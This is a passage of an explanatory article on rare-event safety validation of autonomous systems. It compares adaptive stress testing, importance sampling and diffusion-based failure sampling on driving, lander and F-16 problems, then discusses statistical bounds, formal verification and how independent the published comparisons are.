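This happened at the pedestrian crossing, where the car had almost perfect sensors in the failures the neural network found. No real car has such sensors. The tree search found failures with more sensor noise, which scored worse but were more realistic in this respect.

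The most likely failure path can also belong to a kind of failure that accounts for little of the total risk. For example, a system with 300 disturbances might fail if one particular disturbance rises more than 4 standard deviations above its mean, or if any of the 300 falls more than 4.5 below. The most likely path is of the first kind, and it is about eight times as likely as the best path of the second. But the second kind can happen in 300 ways, so it occurs about 32 times as often as the first. An engineer who fixed only the failure AST returned would remove about 3% of the risk.

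Reliability engineers have long used the most likely failure, called the *design point*, to estimate failure probabilities. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes that the region around this point often contributes much of the failure probability when a problem has few variables. This may not be true with very many variables, according to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022).

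In AST's defense, an engineer debugging software needs an example that is easy to follow, and random noise in 300 numbers makes it hard to see what went wrong. A path without unneeded noise works like a minimal test case, because any disturbance that remains is probably needed to cause the failure. Favoring likely paths also still rules out absurd failures when a more ordinary mistake would have caused a crash.

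That reply justifies using the path to diagnose a fault, but not to judge how common the fault is. A tester can check how much a path depends on unnaturally low noise by adding ordinary noise back and rerunning it many times. In the three-step example, about half of those runs would still fail. If hardly any did, the failure would need conditions that almost never occur.

### Sampling the whole range of failures

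A tester can also try to draw failures at random, in proportion to how often they would occur, instead of searching for one path. This distribution of failures would also be the ideal proposal for importance sampling, because every run would fail and every weight would equal the probability of failure. But constructing it exactly requires the probability that the tester wants to estimate.

*Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) builds up an approximate distribution of failures one step at a time. The method scales the probability density of each disturbance in proportion to how much it changes the chance of failure. In the three-step example, closing 100 ft in the first step raises that chance from 1.9 in a million to 2.3 in a thousand, so the method would multiply the density of that disturbance by about 1,200. Not closing at all lowers the chance to 8 in a billion, so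 the density would fall to 0.4% of its usual value. The thesis found this more efficient than ordinary importance sampling, but the chance of failure has to be estimated for every state, which becomes difficult when there are many.

Sampling failures is easier when the simulator provides gradients. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) used gradients to steer a random walk through the space of failures, so its method cannot test a black box. The method sampled reliably from problems with many disturbances where two methods without gradients struggled. In a test of a car approaching a pedestrian, many of the failures involved sensor noise that made the car misjudge the pedestrian's distance or speed.

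*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The model learns to remove noise from examples, and can then turn pure noise into new ones. Each training example was a full list of disturbances, labelled with the robustness of the resulting run.

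Training began with random runs. After each batch of 10,000, the researchers lowered a robustness threshold so that 30% or 50% of the batch fell below it, and trained the model on all the runs so far that met the earlier threshold. They then used the model to generate runs with lower robustness, and repeated the process until the threshold reached the level that counts as failure.

They compared the model with AST and the cross-entropy method on five problems, giving each method the same number of simulations. To find out what real failures looked like, they collected 1,000 for each problem by direct sampling. For a lunar lander this took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. *Coverage* is the share of the 1,000 sampled failures with at least one generated run close by. The table shows the two hardest problems, the lander and an F-16 autopilot that prevents crashes into the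 ground.

| Problem | Method | Coverage of true failures | Generated runs that fail | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, 400 disturbances | Diffusion | 87.6% | 66.7% | 7.2 |
| Lander, 400 disturbances | AST | 3.1% | 91.2% | 9.2 |
| Lander, 400 disturbances | Cross-entropy | none | 0% | 0.7 |
| F-16, 1,200 disturbances | Diffusion | 98.1% | 68.7% | 7.6 |
| F-16, 1,200 disturbances | AST | 0.2% | 41.0% | 12.9 |
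| F-16, 1,200 disturbances | Cross-entropy | 34.1% | 42.4% | 0.7 |

AST was the best at making the lander fail, but its failures were nearly all alike. Delecki and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to settle on a single kind of failure, which explains only part of the result. The lander's failures fell into two groups, and a method that reproduced one group faithfully would normally cover far more than AST's 3.1%. For the F-16, they found only one group, and AST covered even less. AST's runs were probably unlike natural failures even of the same kind, as the argument about unneeded noise implies.

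The AST result for the F-16 also varied greatly over five training runs, with an average failure rate of 41% and a spread of 49 percentage points. This is consistent with training succeeding in two runs and failing in the other three.

A sample of many failures can be at least as easy to understand as a single failing path. Delecki and colleagues used principal component analysis and found that a constant error in the lander's observed position and orientation made it drift off course. Warner and colleagues later used the same method for the self-driving truck.

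Later work applied the approach to driving. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generated errors in a car's observations of other traffic and judged the resulting collisions by similar measures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) used generated failures to build a driving planner that avoids them. Variety is useful in practice because a planner trained against one kind of crash may learn nothing about the others.

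Failures remain hard to sample when a system can fail in several separate ways. According to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), the amount of computation required often becomes large at about 20 variables, far fewer than the 1,200 in the F-16 problem. *Niching Importance Sampling* warns that methods which always move towards lower robustness can miss the design point and underestimate the risk. The method it proposes is meant for black boxes with several failure regions.

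A diffusion model can also miss a region of failures. Delecki and colleagues could check theirs against failures found by direct sampling, but only because direct sampling was barely possible. If a system fails once in a trillion runs, nobody could collect 1,000 true failures for that comparison.

### When a search finds nothing

Random runs without a failure provide some evidence of safety. If a system failed once in a million runs on average, three million independent random runs would all end safely only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees that result can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, as long as the disturbance model is right. Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, but it is very conservative here and would require about 1.8 trillion runs.

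AST provides no such figure, because the solver chooses its disturbances instead of drawing them at random. Lee and colleagues note that their type of tree search approaches the best path as the number of runs grows without limit. That is little help in judging a search that stops after 2,000 runs, such as those for the 82 starting positions where AST found no near mid-air collision. There may also be no warning of a fault. If the software crashes only when an altitude reading changes at one exact moment, runs in which it changes slightly earlier or later look safe, and the miss distance cannot guide the solver towards the crash.

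Some testers measure how much of the space of possible disturbances they have explored. This works for a handful of variables, but 300 variables give about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, even if each is divided only into "low" and "high".

Littlewood and Strigini observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that anyone who takes a quantitative approach to risk must state the requirement as a number and demonstrate rigorously that the system meets it. A list of failures cannot show that the system meets such a requirement, however long the search.

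Importance sampling can give a tighter error bound than direct sampling. In the three-step example, no failing run has a weight above 2.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, so Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that an estimate from 10,000 runs is within 3.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> of the true probability. For 10,000 runs of direct sampling, it guarantees only that the error is below 0.014. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses guarantees of this type to certify sets of safe starting conditions. These guarantees depend on knowing the largest possible weight, which is easy to find in a formula with three terms and much harder to find for a black box that might have an undiscovered way to fail.

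Formal verification can show that no failure exists within stated limits. In the example, if no step closes the gap by more than 66 ft, three steps close it by at most 198 ft, so the aircraft always pass at least 102 ft apart. This proof covers every combination of disturbances within the limit and requires no simulation. About 1.2% of runs break the limit, so the probability of failure is at most 1.2%. This upper bound is certain, but it is more than 6,000 times the true probability.

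Real software is much harder to verify by proof than simplified models, so the groups that verified ACAS X used simplified versions. If a theorem prover finds no proof, the requirement may still hold. A proof also applies only to the model, so *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a check against the real environment. The verified model allows a range for each probability, and the researchers use new recordings to calculate how confident they can be that the true probabilities lie inside those ranges. If that confidence is low, the proof may not apply to the environment where the system operates.

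### Who ran the comparisons

Kochenderfer, one of AST's inventors, co-wrote the ACAS X comparison with direct sampling, the flight-planning comparison with the cross-entropy method, and the diffusion study, so none of the three is an independent test. The diffusion study is still notable because its results were unfavourable to AST, although Kochenderfer and his co-authors were promoting a new method. They list detailed training settings only for the diffusion model and say that a full search for the best settings would have taken too much computation, so a better-tuned AST solver might have done better. More tuning would probably not close the gap in coverage, because AST is not rewarded for variety.

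The ARCH-COMP friendly competition regularly compares falsification tools. In 2019, S-TaLiRo and three other tools were tested on six standard problems, and the organisers recorded how often each found a violation and how many simulations it needed. A tool called falsify, which uses deep reinforcement learning, did best and sometimes needed only one simulation after training. Corso and colleagues suggested that future contests should also compare running times, which would help to show how much time training adds.

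This contest was not fully independent either, because developers of all four tools helped write the report. But the rivals had agreed on the problems and the scoring, which makes it harder for one team to choose a test that suits its own method. The AST Toolbox did not take part, and the scoring would have given it no credit for finding a more likely failure than its competitors found.
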